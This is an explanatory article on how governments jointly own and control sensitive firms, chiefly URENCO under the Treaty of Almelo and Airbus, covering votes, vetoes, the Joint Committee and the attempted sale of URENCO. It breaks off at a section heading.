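# Joint state ownership of sensitive technology firms: URENCO, Airbus and a possible international AI developer

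## What governments share when they jointly own a firm

In joint state ownership, two or more governments own a company together or steer one through shareholders they control. Governments have mostly used it for technologies that are expensive to develop and have military uses, where no partner would accept another owning the firm alone. The fullest examples are two European companies, URENCO and Airbus. URENCO enriches uranium for nuclear power stations, and Britain, Germany and the Netherlands supervise its technology under a treaty. Airbus builds aircraft and weapons, and France, Germany and Spain all hold shares in it. There are now also proposals for several states to jointly own an advanced AI developer, which can be tested against the record of these two firms.

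A government that joins a jointly owned firm may receive a share of the profits, shareholder votes, board seats, or a veto over certain decisions. These can be allocated separately, and doing so is much of the work of designing the firm.

### Why enrichment and aircraft are sensitive

About 0.7% of the atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235, which split easily and can sustain a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest are uranium-238, which cannot sustain one by themselves. Enrichment raises the percentage of uranium-235. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5% uranium-235, while nuclear weapons typically use about 90%.

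In a gas centrifuge, the operator feeds uranium hexafluoride, a gaseous compound of uranium, into a tall cylinder that spins very fast. The slightly heavier molecules move towards the wall, leaving the gas nearer the centre a little richer in uranium-235. A single machine has little effect, so a plant links many of them into cascades, in which each stage passes its richer gas to the next.

The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or weapons material. An operator who wants weapons material can run the gas through more stages, or feed already enriched gas back in at the start. Most of the work goes into reaching the low enrichment used in reactor fuel. In natural uranium, about one atom in 140 is uranium-235. To reach 4%, the plant has to remove about 115 of the other atoms, which leaves only about 24 more to remove to reach weapons grade, about 90%. By the industry's standard measure, the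 separative work unit (SWU), reaching 4% takes roughly three quarters of the effort of reaching 90%, on ordinary assumptions about how much uranium-235 the plant leaves in its waste. A centrifuge plant is also compact and uses modest amounts of power, which makes a secret one hard to find. Commercial demand is also moving towards higher enrichment. Urenco (2026), in its half-year results, described preparations to supply fuels enriched to between 5 and 10%, and others enriched up to 20%.

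With large aircraft and missiles, governments mainly fear that a partner will cut off supply, whereas with enrichment they mainly fear that the technology will spread or that a partner will misuse it. A country that cannot build airliners must buy them from one that can, and the seller's government may hold back spare parts, software or export licences in a dispute. The dependence is more direct with missiles, since a state at war does not want to ask a neighbour's permission to restock. Both fears give a government reason to want a say in the firm, though not necessarily the same kind of say.

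### Why states share a firm

The plainest reason for governments to own a firm jointly is to share its costs. Airbus spent €3.2 billion of its own money on research and development in 2025, and another €4.0 billion on plant, equipment and other long-lived assets, according to Airbus' *Financial Statements 2025*. The same accounts mention refundable advances from European governments, which help fund development and which Airbus repays under agreed conditions. URENCO is far smaller but also needs heavy investment. Its capital spending of €615.8 million in 2025 (Urenco, 2026) was 29% of its revenue.

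Spending on that scale needs a market larger than one country. European customers accounted for only about 41% of Airbus's 2025 revenue, and URENCO sells to more than 50 customers in over 20 countries. Each partner also brings its home customers, since a government that part-owns a supplier has less reason to favour a rival.

States also share ownership to gain access to technology that a partner already has. The early division of work at Airbus reflected both national strengths and bargaining between governments. According to the Université populaire de Toulouse's *Airbus un empire politiquement intouchable*, the governments negotiated a split in which the French took the cockpit and centre section, the Germans the fuselage, the British the wings and the Spanish the tail. Under that arrangement, no partner could finish an aircraft alone. Firms still make similar bargains. In October 2025,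 Airbus agreed with Leonardo of Italy and Thales of France to pool their satellite businesses in a new company under joint control, in which Airbus would own 35% and the other two 32.5% each.

Governments' remaining motive is to watch one another. A government with a seat inside a firm learns where the technology is going and who is buying it, and may be able to object before a transfer happens. This matters most for enrichment, where each partner wants assurance that the others are not preparing a weapon or selling the means to make one. At Airbus, this monitoring has more to do with jobs and influence. According to the German news report *Airbus plädiert für Ende von Industrienationalismus* (2026), the company's chair, René Obermann, urged Europeans in July 2026 to cooperate better on arms and give up "industrial nationalism". Three months later, in *Airbus*, an article for a Greek aviation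 magazine, Καραϊωσηφίδης (2026) described a debate in France over the growing number of Germans in the group's top management.

These motives conflict. A government that mainly wants to spread the cost should welcome more partners and leave the managers free to sell widely, while one that mainly wants to keep watch will prefer few partners and a veto.

### The two firms today

URENCO dates from 1970, when the British, Dutch and West German governments signed the Treaty of Almelo, and became an English private limited company on 31 August 1971. According to URENCO's *Governance* page, the British government holds one third of the shares through Enrichment Investments Limited and the Dutch government one third through Ultra-Centrifuge Nederland. The German third belongs to two utilities, E.ON and RWE, rather than to the German state, and they own it equally through a holding company. The firm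 has plants in Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States. In 2025 it earned €248.5 million on revenue of €2.1 billion. Revenue in the first half of 2026 fell to €645.4 million, from €830.4 million a year earlier, which URENCO attributed largely to the timing of deliveries. The order book, a better guide to the direction of the business, grew from €21.3 billion to €27.3 billion in those six months, with contracts that run into the 2040s.

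Airbus in its present form began in July 2000, when Aerospatiale Matra of France, DASA of Germany and CASA of Spain merged into the European Aeronautic Defence and Space Company, or EADS. The group was renamed Airbus Group in 2014 and Airbus in 2017. It is publicly traded, and Airbus's investor information says the governments hold their stakes through three holding companies: SOGEPA for France, GZBV for Germany and SEPI for Spain. Simply Wall St's *Airbus Ownership*, an investor data page, lists 85,459,843 shares for SOGEPA and 85,410,619 for KfW, the state development bank through which Germany holds its stake. Each holding is about 10.8% of Airbus's 792,283,683 issued shares. Université populaire de Toulouse gives the same percentages for mid-2026 and puts Spain's stake at just over 4%, so the three states together own roughly a quarter of the company. Capital Research, an American fund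 manager, holds 9.9%, almost as much as France or Germany.

Airbus is much larger than URENCO. Airbus (2026) reported revenue of €73.4 billion for 2025, about 35 times URENCO's, with about a fifth coming from defence work. It delivered 793 airliners that year. The group had 166,876 employees at the end of March 2026, according to its first-quarter results (Airbus, 2026). Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was €50.6 billion, and it had 9,310 airliners on order at the end of September, according to ATC News' *Airbus reports Nine-Month 2026 results* (2026).

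### Four places where control can sit

Rules about who decides in a jointly owned firm can be set in a treaty, a contract between shareholders, the firm's articles of association, or national law. The partners' choice matters because it determines who can change the rules.

A treaty binds governments, and shareholders cannot overturn it by vote. Changing it usually takes the consent of every signatory and often of their parliaments, so it is the slowest and most durable instrument. The Treaty of Almelo created a Joint Committee of government representatives that supervises the technology at URENCO but has no role in day-to-day operations.

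A shareholder pact is a contract among some shareholders on how they will vote, whom they will support as directors and when they may sell. It binds only those who sign it, and they can change it without asking anyone else. If one of them breaks it, the others can go to a court or an arbitrator. From 2000 the French and Spanish states steered EADS through such a pact with private shareholders. The German party to it was the carmaker DaimlerChrysler, not the German government.

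The articles of association are the firm's internal constitution. Unlike a pact, they bind every shareholder, including later buyers. Among other things, they set how the board takes decisions and which decisions, known as reserved matters, need more than a simple majority. Articles are usually hard to amend. English company law, which governs URENCO, requires three quarters of the votes cast, so an owner of one third can block any amendment without negotiating a special right to do so.

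These arrangements all operate under national law, which a single parliament can change without consulting the co-owners. National law also limits what a state can expect from the directors it chooses. Section 172 of Britain's Companies Act 2006 requires each director to promote the success of the company for its members as a whole, so a director nominated by a government may not simply follow that government's orders. Airbus is subject to Dutch company law and, because its shares trade in France, Germany and Spain, to certain laws in those countries, according to its *Powers* page. The host state, where a firm's plants, computers or staff are located, can also influence the firm through its licensing and security laws. American regulators license URENCO's plant in New Mexico, for example, although the United States owns no part of the company.

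### Shares, votes, directors and vetoes: an invented firm

Suppose a company called Kestrel makes rocket engines and has 100 shares, each with one vote. Northland's government owns 40, Southland's government owns 20, and private investors own the other 40. If Kestrel pays out €10 million in profit, Northland gets €4 million, Southland €2 million and the investors €4 million. Each owner's share of the firm's profits and value is called its economic interest. At this stage, each owner's share of the votes equals its economic interest. Northland is the largest state owner, but Southland and the investors can together outvote it by 60 to 40.

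Now the two governments sign a shareholder pact in which they pool their 60 votes and agree to cast them only as both decide. This gives them parity, meaning that the named owners have equal votes regardless of how much money each has put in. The pooled votes are enough to decide every ordinary vote, so the investors can no longer carry anything by themselves, even though they own as much of the firm as Northland does. Southland still collects a fifth of the profits but now has an equal say in how a majority of the votes are cast.

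The pact must also cover disagreements between the two states. If the pool abstained, the investors' 40 votes would decide the matter, which neither government wants. The pact therefore requires the pool to vote against any proposal on which the states differ. The proposal then fails and the status quo remains, which is a deadlock.

Shareholders elect directors to run a company from day to day. At Airbus's 2026 annual meeting, for instance, shareholders reappointed three directors for three-year terms (Airbus, 2026). Kestrel has nine directors. Under the pact, each government picks three, the pool votes all six in, and the other three are independents whom both governments accept. Neither government has a majority on the board, so each needs support from other directors to pass a decision.

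Finally, Kestrel's articles make selling the engine plant or licensing the engine design abroad a reserved matter, which means that seven of the nine directors must agree. If Southland's three directors vote no, only six votes remain, so Southland has a veto, the power of one party to stop a decision that the others support. Southland can use it to stop Kestrel from selling the plant, but not to make Kestrel build a new one in Southland.

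| | Northland | Southland | Private investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic interest | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Votes under the pact | Equal say over a pool of 60 | Equal say over a pool of 60 | 40 |
| Directors it picks | 3 | 3 | None |
| Veto over reserved matters | Yes | Yes | No |

Southland could even sell all 20 of its shares and keep some control if it first obtained a golden share, a special share or contract that gives a government specific powers over a firm regardless of how much it owns. For example, Southland might keep the right to veto any sale of the design, but receive no profits and have no ordinary votes.

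Real firms have separated ownership from votes just as sharply. *EADS Participations BV*, an entry in the register of the Dutch financial markets regulator (AFM), shows that in November 2006 a company of that name owned no shares in EADS but held 472,476,279 votes, about 58% of the total. AFM's *The French Government* lists the French state with 125,049,142 shares and 243,574,676 votes in April 2013. Dutch disclosure rules count the votes of all parties to a voting agreement towards each of them, so a large figure may reflect the parties' combined votes rather than what one government could direct alone. For example, AFM's *Sociedad Estatal de Participaciones Industriales* lists Spain's holding company SEPI with 372,978,893 votes in December 2012 through a "voting rights agreement". That was some 45% of the total, far more than Spain could have directed by itself.

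A partner's veto also doesn't depend on the size of its stake. Airbus owns 37.5% of MBDA, a missile maker it shares with BAE Systems of Britain and Leonardo of Italy, and received €314 million in dividends from that stake in 2025. The size of a partner's stake determines its dividend, but Airbus's joint ventures need the partners' unanimous consent for all relevant activities, according to its accounts, so even the smallest partner can block them.

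## The treaty above the company: URENCO's Joint Committee

Each of URENCO's three governments can also block certain decisions, but its veto comes from the Treaty of Almelo and doesn't depend on owning shares. Ministers signed the treaty in the Dutch town of Almelo on 4 March 1970. Britain ratified it in March 1971, the Netherlands in June and West Germany on 19 July, when it came into force, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Verdragenbank, *Collaboration in the development and exploitation of the gas centrifuge process*). The full text, published by the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office as *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), has 17 articles and two annexes, one on patents and the other on secrecy.

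### The bargain of 1968 to 1970

All three countries were developing centrifuges when they began to negotiate in 1968. They expected nuclear power to grow rapidly, as the treaty's preamble records. The United States supplied most of the West's enriched uranium, and they wanted a European source. Britain had nuclear weapons, but West Germany and the Netherlands did not, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in July 1968, would commit those two never to acquire any.

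The partners divided the work by country. On 19 December 1969 the British government told the House of Commons that the first plants, at Capenhurst in Britain and Almelo in the Netherlands, would together provide 350 tonnes of separative work a year, or 350,000 separative work units (SWU) (Hansard 1969). West Germany would host the headquarters of a joint enterprise for design and construction, but initially no enrichment plant. By the end of 2012, URENCO's capacity was 16.9 million SWU a year, about 48 times the initial plan, according to *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?* (Hibbs and Rengifo 2013).

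The states would own the enterprise equally, but one country's centrifuge might turn out better than another's, so Annex I used royalties to pay each state for its technology. Each state would license its existing patents and know-how to the joint enterprise. An Evaluation Group, with one member from each state, would compare how much each state's technology had contributed to the first joint plant design and set a royalty as a percentage of the value of the plants using that design. The country with the best machine would earn more, but it would not get a larger stake or an extra vote. For example, if the group set the royalty at 2% on £100 million of plant and judged the contributions to be 50%, 30% and 20%, the enterprise would owe the three governments £1 million, £600,000 and £400,000.

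The governments may have chosen unanimity because, according to the preamble, any cooperation has to be consistent with the non-proliferation policies of all the contracting states. Under majority voting, two governments could have sent centrifuge technology to a country that the third considered dangerous, and the third would have shared the responsibility.

Britain probably also wanted a joint high-technology project because it would tie Britain to two members of the European Economic Community. France had vetoed British applications to join the Community in 1963 and 1967. The preamble mentions fitting the collaboration into "an enlarged European community", and Article XIV required the partners to review the treaty if Britain joined Euratom, the Community's atomic energy organisation.

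### An equal stake for each state, or for a firm it names

Article I(3) gives each state the right to take part in the joint firms "on a basis of equality of interest" with the others. The English, German and Dutch texts are equally authoritative. The Dutch version, in Tractatenblad's *Samenwerking bij de ontwikkeling en exploitatie van het gas-ultracentrifuge-procédé* (1970), is close to the English. The German version uses *gleicher Anteile* (equal shares), which makes it clearer that the clause concerns stakes in the firms.

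A state may hold its stake itself or nominate a commercial firm to do so. West Germany nominated URANIT, according to *Förderung und Forschung für Urananreicherung in Deutschland*, a German federal government answer to parliamentary questions. A state that nominates a firm gives up the dividends and shareholder votes but keeps its seat on the Joint Committee.

*Medien* (Käckenhoff and Hansen, 2026), a Reuters report of 13 November 2026, cited accounts in two German newspapers that the government wants to take over the German third of URENCO. The government and the two utilities that own the stake declined to comment. If the deal goes ahead, Germany will gain a shareholder's votes and income, but it will still have one vote on the Joint Committee.

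### What the committee decides

Under Article II, each government sends one accredited representative to the Joint Committee. Each representative has one vote and may bring advisers, and the committee makes all decisions unanimously. The chair rotates among the states each year, and the governments split the administrative costs equally. Article II(5) sets out what the committee does.

| Clause | Matter | The committee's role |
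|---|---|---|
| (a) | Safeguards, the inspections and accounting that check whether nuclear material stays in permitted use | Decides any question |
| (b) | Secrecy gradings and security procedures | Decides any question |
| (c) | Agreements with other states or international bodies | Advises the three governments on conditions |
| (d) | Transfers of information, licences, and exports of equipment or materials outside the three countries | Decides on each proposal |
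| (e) | The joint firms' founding documents and composition | Approves them and decides on any change |
| (f) | Sites of major installations | Approves the firms' proposals |
| (g) | Royalties for each state's earlier technology | Arranges assessment and payment |
| (h) | Research that the governments jointly fund | Approves programmes and considers changes to the governments' share of the cost |
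| (i) | Technical or economic changes likely to affect the business significantly | Decides on a response or recommends one to the governments |
| (j) | The meaning of the treaty, when a joint firm asks | Gives a ruling |

Under Article II(6), the committee also had to approve any clause with major financial implications in the main contracts between the firms. This was the governments' closest control over money, and it lasted only while the firms were building their first 350 tonnes of capacity.

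Under the clause on composition, changes of ownership come before the committee. According to Hibbs and Rengifo, the committee must agree by consensus to any sale of shares.

The clause on exports is potentially broader, because it covers materials as well as equipment. Enriched uranium is a material that the firms process, so the clause, read literally, requires a unanimous vote for every delivery to a customer outside the three countries. In practice, the committee discusses the non-proliferation side of URENCO's American supply relationships but does not approve individual cases for that market, according to the Bundesregierung's *URENCO-Uran für Dual-Use-Atomreaktoren der USA zur Herstellung von Tritium für Atomwaffen* (2017). The rule is stricter for HALEU, a reactor fuel with just under 20% uranium-235. URENCO raised the subject with the governments in 2017, and in 2019 the Bundesregierung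 told parliament that any production and supply would need the committee's approval case by case.

Under Article II(7), the committee can also issue directives, which the joint firms have a duty to carry out. A directive must follow from a decision under Article II(5) or II(6), so it needs all three votes and must concern a matter on the list. No government can use a directive to give URENCO orders without the agreement of the other two.

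The treaty sets no penalty for a firm that ignores a directive, and the firm is not a party to it, so the governments have to rely on other instruments, such as the founding documents that the committee approves and the licences that national regulators issue. Enforcement is easier when the owners are friendly. When the shareholders were trying to sell URENCO in the 2010s, the German government insisted on a legal framework that would let the three governments keep enforcing the treaty under different owners.

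### What stays with the managers

The list in Article II(5) leaves out prices, borrowing, dividends, wages and the choice of directors. As Hibbs and Rengifo describe, URENCO's board needs the committee's approval only in the areas the treaty assigns to the committee. The German government takes the same view in *Aktuelle Entwicklungen bei der Uranium Enrichment Company* (2026), writing that it monitors non-proliferation with its partners and leaves economic decisions to the company.

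In 2013, the Dutch government set conditions for selling its shares in URENCO. It wanted the three governments to have a say over new enrichment contracts and the hiring of directors, and the right to dismiss a director who exposed the company to proliferation or safety risks. These demands suggest that the treaty had not clearly given the committee these rights.

The committee hears about business plans that it has no power to decide. URENCO took part in U-Battery, a project to design a small reactor of about 4 megawatts that could power remote settlements. The governments had received updates on it since 2008 through reports on the state of the business. When members of parliament asked in 2019 whether Germany had vetoed the project, the federal government replied that it checked only the non-proliferation aspects, which gave no grounds for objection. It added that investment and development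 decisions fall outside the committee's control.

This division can leave nobody answerable for a politically awkward decision. In 2020, while Germany was phasing out nuclear power, URENCO joined a consortium promoting a new British nuclear power station, Sizewell C, and announced plans for a small reactor in the Netherlands. The Berlin daily taz reported in *Großbritannien und Niederlande* that the plans had not come before the committee. The economics ministry said that business decisions belonged to the shareholders. RWE, one of the two German shareholders, said that its stake was purely financial and that it had no part in operations. The other, E.ON, said that operations were a matter for URENCO.

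### The clauses that hold the partners together

A veto over the joint firm would achieve little if a partner could take the technology and start another firm. Article III(1) therefore bars each state from exploiting the centrifuge commercially outside the partnership, or from helping anyone else to do so. In return, the joint firms must use their best endeavours to meet enrichment orders from customers in the three countries, even if this means building new capacity. They must accept such an order if the customer's government, or firms in its territory, agree to cover any extra finance the other partners will not provide. This lets a state give up its own commercial centrifuge plant without losing access to fuel.

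Article III(2) extends the rule to research. A partner government that wants to pay for work on a better centrifuge for commercial use must first offer the programme to the joint firm, which has four months to accept. If the firm does not accept in that time, the government may go ahead, but before using the results it must offer them to the firm on fair and reasonable terms and wait another four months. The duty covers only centrifuges, so a state could develop another method, such as laser enrichment, without offering it to the firm. However, Article III(3) requires the partners to tell one another about developments that might significantly affect the centrifuge business.

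The non-proliferation promises in Article VI distinguish between Britain and its partners. Under the first paragraph, the three states must ensure that nobody uses the technology or material to help a non-nuclear-weapon state acquire nuclear weapons. A non-nuclear-weapon state is defined as one that had not exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which includes West Germany and the Netherlands but not Britain. Under the second paragraph, the joint firms may not make weapons-grade uranium for nuclear weapons in any of the three countries. Article VII adds safeguards to verify both promises.

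Annex II contains the secrecy rules. A state that receives a classified document may not lower its classification level without the consent of the state it came from, and visitors to restricted areas need accreditation from their own government. If someone leaks secrets that the collaboration has produced, the committee must hear of it without delay, but only the state where the leak occurred can investigate and prosecute.

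These rules did not prevent serious thefts, because a unanimous committee can stop an official transfer but not a spy at a supplier. Agents of Pakistan and Iraq stole centrifuge technology in the 1970s and 1980s, and the know-how that A. Q. Khan took from the Netherlands later turned up in secret programmes in Pakistan, Libya and Iran, according to Hibbs and Rengifo. Since at least the mid-1990s, the three countries have shared a data protection system supported by their counterintelligence agencies.

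If the partners disagree about what the treaty means, Article VIII sends the dispute to the committee and then to the governments. If neither settles it, any party to the dispute can ask for arbitration, unless another state objects on security grounds. Each side appoints one arbitrator, and those two choose a chair. The panel decides by majority, without appeal. The security exception is important because a state could plausibly object on security grounds to arbitration of almost any serious dispute about centrifuges.

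Article XV allows a state to leave on one year's written notice once the treaty has been in force for ten years. A state could first have given notice in July 1981 and left in July 1982. The Verdragenbank entry lists no withdrawal by any of the three. Under Article XVII, a departing state would remain bound by the articles on secrecy, non-proliferation and safeguards until the partners agreed on replacements. Those articles do not include the ban on commercial competition, so a former partner could try to enter the enrichment market, but it would still have to protect the secrets it had learned.

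### A request from a fourth state

Suppose Norvia, an invented country without nuclear weapons, asks URENCO for a licence to build its own centrifuges. The steps below follow only the 1970 treaty. Today France would also have a say, because under a 2005 treaty the centrifuge technology belongs to a company that URENCO owns jointly with a French firm.

URENCO's managers would negotiate draft terms, and its board would judge whether the deal made commercial sense. The board could turn Norvia down by itself but would need the Joint Committee's approval to accept, because Article II(5)(d) requires a committee decision on any licence to use the technology outside the three countries and on any transfer of the information behind it. If Norvia also wanted to buy finished machines, the committee would have to decide on that export too.

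Each government would then work out its position. According to the German government, its economics ministry led on URENCO in 2017 and consulted other ministries as needed, with no special body to prepare for committee meetings.

The three representatives would need to settle how inspectors would check Norvia's plant and how Norvia would protect the drawings. They could also advise their governments on a treaty with Norvia, which the three governments would conclude jointly under Article IX. Similar questions came up in 1988, when URENCO was planning an American plant with the Duke Power Company. A British minister promised that the three governments would ensure appropriate safeguards there under Article VII (Hansard 1988).

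If all three vote yes, URENCO can sign, subject to any conditions the committee imposes by directive. Parliaments may still hold up a treaty with the new partner. The Dutch parliament debated the 2005 treaty with France for two years. If the governments had good reason to expect Norvia to build a bomb, approving the licence would breach their undertaking in Article VI.

If Britain and Germany vote yes and the Netherlands votes no, the proposal fails. Britain and Germany cannot license the technology themselves, because Article III bars them from commercial centrifuge work outside the partnership and Article IV(2) restricts what they may do with information they received through it. They could seek arbitration over the treaty's meaning, for instance by arguing that this licence never needed a vote, but the Netherlands could block the arbitration on security grounds. Even if it went ahead,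 the arbitrators could interpret the treaty but could not change the Dutch vote.

The Dutch representative could achieve the same result by delaying the vote, since the treaty sets no deadline for committee decisions. The treaty also does not specify whether an abstention counts as consent. Britain and Germany would have to bargain for Dutch consent, perhaps by offering a black-box arrangement in which Norvia hosts the centrifuges without access to their design.

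### The committee in use

Most of the public evidence about the committee comes from answers to members of parliament. In February 1979, for example, the British energy secretary reported that the three governments had agreed to raise capacity to 600 tonnes a year at Almelo and 400 at Capenhurst (Hansard, 1979). They had also approved a German URENCO company, a centrifuge assembly plant and, later, an enrichment plant at Gronau in West Germany, but would consult again before work on the enrichment plant began. Eight years after the treaty came into force, West Germany was closer to having an enrichment plant, which the original bargain had not given it.

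The governments also discussed the attempted sale of URENCO continually at committee meetings, according to the German government's *Verkauf von Uranfabriken der URENCO*, which mentions a test of buyers' interest in late 2014.

The official answers rarely go further than this. In 2017 members of the German parliament asked about a $500 million contract to supply enriched uranium to the Tennessee Valley Authority, an American power company. The United States makes tritium, a gas that boosts the yield of nuclear warheads, in one of the Authority's reactors and planned to use others. According to an American government report that the members cited, the committee had accepted a legal opinion in 2005 that URENCO could supply such reactors. The German government replied that it had no such opinion and that, to its knowledge, nobody was using URENCO's material to make tritium. It would not discuss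 what the committee might have seen, so the 2005 decision remains unconfirmed. It explained that the three governments had agreed on "strict confidentiality" when they set up the committee, and that releasing any information required the consent of the other two, which Germany had not been able to get in the time available.

The secrecy makes it hard to judge how often the veto matters. The German answers of 2017, 2019 and 2026 report no proposal that failed because one state refused. A government that expects a refusal may drop a proposal before a vote, which would leave no public record. Hibbs and Rengifo mention occasions when one or more governments voiced concern about URENCO's prospective foreign partners, but give no details.

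In the most revealing case, which is still under way, Britain has formally asked URENCO to help re-establish a fuel cycle for defence reactors. URENCO announced the request in June 2026, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026). British submarines run on weapons-grade uranium, and the panel, a group of independent nuclear experts, found that the treaty does not rule out producing this fuel. Article VI(2) prohibits the joint firms from making weapons-grade uranium for weapons, but not for submarine fuel. Article III restricts commercial work, and a separate military plant would not be commercial. The panel also found that the committee has no explicit power to deny centrifuges to one of the three partners. The clause on exports and licences, for example, applies only to transfers outside the partners'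 territories, so it does not cover transfers to Britain.

The panel does not discuss Article IV(2), which lets a government use information it received through the treaty only for the collaboration, unless the partners agree otherwise. On its face, this could limit a purely national military project. The Dutch government's position suggests that the partners did agree otherwise. In *Brief van de minister van Buitenlandse Zaken*, the Dutch foreign minister, Berendsen (2026), told parliament that Britain had reserved the right to use URENCO's technology for national defence when the company was founded. The panel could not tell whether anyone had documented that reservation at the time.

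Berendsen also wrote that URENCO is obliged to cooperate with the request, but did not name the relevant clause. Article II(7) is an unlikely basis, since a directive requires all three governments to agree. A more likely basis is the duty in Article III(1) to meet orders from customers in the three countries, if that duty covers military customers.

In Germany the dispute is over whether unanimity amounts to a veto. taz's *Deutscher Urananreicherer* reports that Mareike Hermeier, a member of parliament for the Left party, argues that it does. The treaty supports her only in part. If URENCO built a major new installation for the project as part of the joint business, the committee would have to approve the site, and Germany could refuse. A separate British plant might never come before the committee. The German government has said that Britain does not plan to use uranium enriched in Germany.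 Neither the government nor URENCO would tell taz whether URENCO's research arm in Gronau is providing services or know-how for the British programme.

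## Equal thirds and the difficulty of selling: URENCO's owners

The British and Dutch governments both supervise URENCO and own shares in it. The German government supervises it through a seat on the Joint Committee, but E.ON and RWE own the German shares. The German government and the two companies can therefore take opposite positions on URENCO. They did so in 2016, and an attempt to sell it collapsed.

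### Two directors from each third

Each of the three shareholders appoints two non-executive directors, according to Urenco's *Annual report and accounts 2025*. Together they choose a seventh by unanimous resolution, and the board elects that director as chair. The board also picks the two executive directors. Britain and the Netherlands together appoint four of the nine directors, one short of a majority.

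The owners have appointed directors with different backgrounds to URENCO's board. Alan Bevan, E.ON's head of mergers and acquisitions, also manages the utility's stake in URENCO and several other "non-core" holdings. Renee Jones-Bos is a former Dutch ambassador to the United States and Russia. When Evelyn Dickey joined in October 2024, URENCO described her as "representing the UK Government", although her legal duty is to the company. URENCO acknowledges in its annual report that none of the non-executive directors counts as independent under Britain's corporate governance code, because shareholders appoint them.

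The board approves the business plan, the budget, major investments and senior appointments. Every shareholder must agree to changes in the corporate structure. They must also all agree before URENCO issues new shares, so no owner can enlarge its stake by putting in more money than the others will accept. Since a third of the votes can already block a change to the articles, the two utilities have a veto both by law and by contract.

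Under a financial policy that all the shareholders support, URENCO's annual dividend may not exceed its net income until its finances comfortably meet the thresholds for a BBB+ credit rating from S&P and Baa1 from Moody's. For 2025 the company set a dividend of €300 million, or €100 million for each one-third stake. This was more than its net income for the year, which implies that the board thought its finances comfortably met those thresholds.

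URENCO's governance page, *Our governance*, mentions the shareholder agreements behind these rules, but the company does not publish them. Outsiders therefore have no full list of the decisions that need unanimity and cannot see how the owners are meant to settle a disagreement. The page also does not state whether an owner must offer its shares to the others before selling to an outsider, as the states that own Airbus must.

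### Why the owners wanted to sell

In October 2009 the British government included URENCO in a £16 billion programme of asset sales to reduce the national debt, according to World Nuclear News' *UK seeks advisers for Urenco sale*. On 22 April 2013 it told parliament that it was going ahead with preparations for a sale, explaining that it did not keep shares in companies "where the shareholding itself does not deliver any policy objective" (Hansard, *Written Statements*, 2013). The sale depended on getting value for money and fully protecting Britain's security and non-proliferation interests.

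According to Hibbs and Rengifo, the German utilities had wanted to leave URENCO for over a decade, mainly for business reasons, and Germany's 2011 decision to phase out nuclear power made them more determined.

The Dutch government was the reluctant seller, and in 2012 it still wanted to keep the existing structure on security grounds. In May 2013 the finance minister, Jeroen Dijsselbloem, told the lower house of parliament in a letter that the government had changed its position (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Minister van Financiën*, 2013). If Britain and the utilities sold, the Netherlands would be left with one third among new and probably private owners. The cabinet considered buying more shares unrealistic because of the cost. Selling together also promised a better price, since buyers usually pay more for control than for a minority stake.

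Press reports valued the British third at about £3 billion (Bawden 2013, *Government to go ahead with Urenco stake sell-off*), which implies roughly £9 billion for the whole company. Hibbs and Rengifo cited estimates of around $15 billion, slightly higher at the exchange rates of the time. They wrote that the press expected buyers from countries including Canada, France, Japan, Singapore and South Korea.

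An owner that wanted to sell needed more than a willing buyer. The British announcement, *Government to proceed with Urenco sale to realise value for the taxpayer*, stated that a final decision would need the support of the Dutch and German governments and of the other shareholders. A change of ownership also needed the Joint Committee's approval. In 2013 the parties agreed that no shareholder would sell until they had secured the public interest in non-proliferation and safety. This agreement made selling a joint process, because an owner that wanted to sell quickly had to wait for the slowest negotiation.

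### The Dutch case for a public majority

Dijsselbloem explained in his letter why shares mattered to the Netherlands when it already had a treaty veto. The Treaty of Almelo places no direct obligations on URENCO or its shareholders. The British and Dutch governments could ensure that the company carried out the committee's decisions because together they owned two thirds of it. He called this "positive control". The public shareholders appointed most of the board, could block any shareholder resolution and could keep unwelcome investors from taking control. Today the two governments appoint most of the six directors chosen by individual shareholders, but not most of the whole board.

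A British sale would have cut the state-owned share from two thirds to one third. The Netherlands could still have blocked some decisions, but it could no longer have counted on a majority to make the company act.

The cabinet therefore wanted new legal powers for the three governments before anyone sold. Besides a say over enrichment contracts and directors, it asked for the right to approve each shareholder and the size of its stake, and to take away a shareholder's votes. The governments could also stop the sale of crucial assets, set standards for financial management, and forbid or require certain activities on safety grounds. With these powers, they could have overruled a new controlling owner on the company's most important decisions. British and German representatives and prospective buyers warned that the terms would put investors off, according to Hibbs and Rengifo.

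### Whether a change of owners would spread the technology

Hibbs and Rengifo, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in October 2013, thought a sale was unlikely to increase the risk of proliferation, because governments, not shareholders, guard the technology. A buyer of URENCO shares would not receive the centrifuge designs, which belong to a separate technology company. Shareholders have no seat on the committee of governments that protects those designs. A new owner also could not insist on a plant in its own country, since all three governments would have to agree. Private companies had owned the German third for decades without challenging the governments' authority over secret information.

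They did see a danger that private owners from outside the three countries might press the Joint Committee to relax its oversight. They suggested a new agreement setting out the governments' rights in more detail.

The Dutch worried more about how the company would behave than about its secrets. An investor who never saw a centrifuge drawing could still sell an important plant, weaken the company's finances or delay a committee decision. The Council of State, which advises the Dutch government on legislation, shared some of this concern. In its opinion of January 2015, printed in Staatscourant's *Advies Raad van State inzake het voorstel van wet* (2017), the Council found that state shareholdings were the most effective protection in the existing situation. It suggested that the Netherlands might keep a substantial stake, at least until it had some experience with the new rules.

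Dutch members of parliament disagreed about public ownership of URENCO. The lower house rejected two motions, one to explore buying 51% of the company, which would have ended the equal thirds, and one to declare the shares strategic. In written questions published in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2017), the liberal VVD asked what owning shares added if legislation protected the public interest better. The economics minister, Henk Kamp, replied that the cabinet preferred legislation but needed majority public ownership until it was in place. The Socialist Party asked about taking the privately owned third into public hands.

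In 2009 Gordon Brown, then Britain's prime minister, made a sale subject to "security issues being addressed". The 2013 statement kept a similar condition but denied that the shares served any policy purpose. A government can consistently hold both positions if it does not need to own the shares itself but worries about who else might own them.

The history supports Hibbs and Rengifo on secrecy. Centrifuge technology was stolen in the 1970s, when all of URENCO's owners came from the three treaty countries, so restricting ownership had not kept the designs safe. The Dutch worry about control looks better founded, because a private shareholder later blocked a reform that all three governments had accepted.

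### The stock-market listing that stopped the sale

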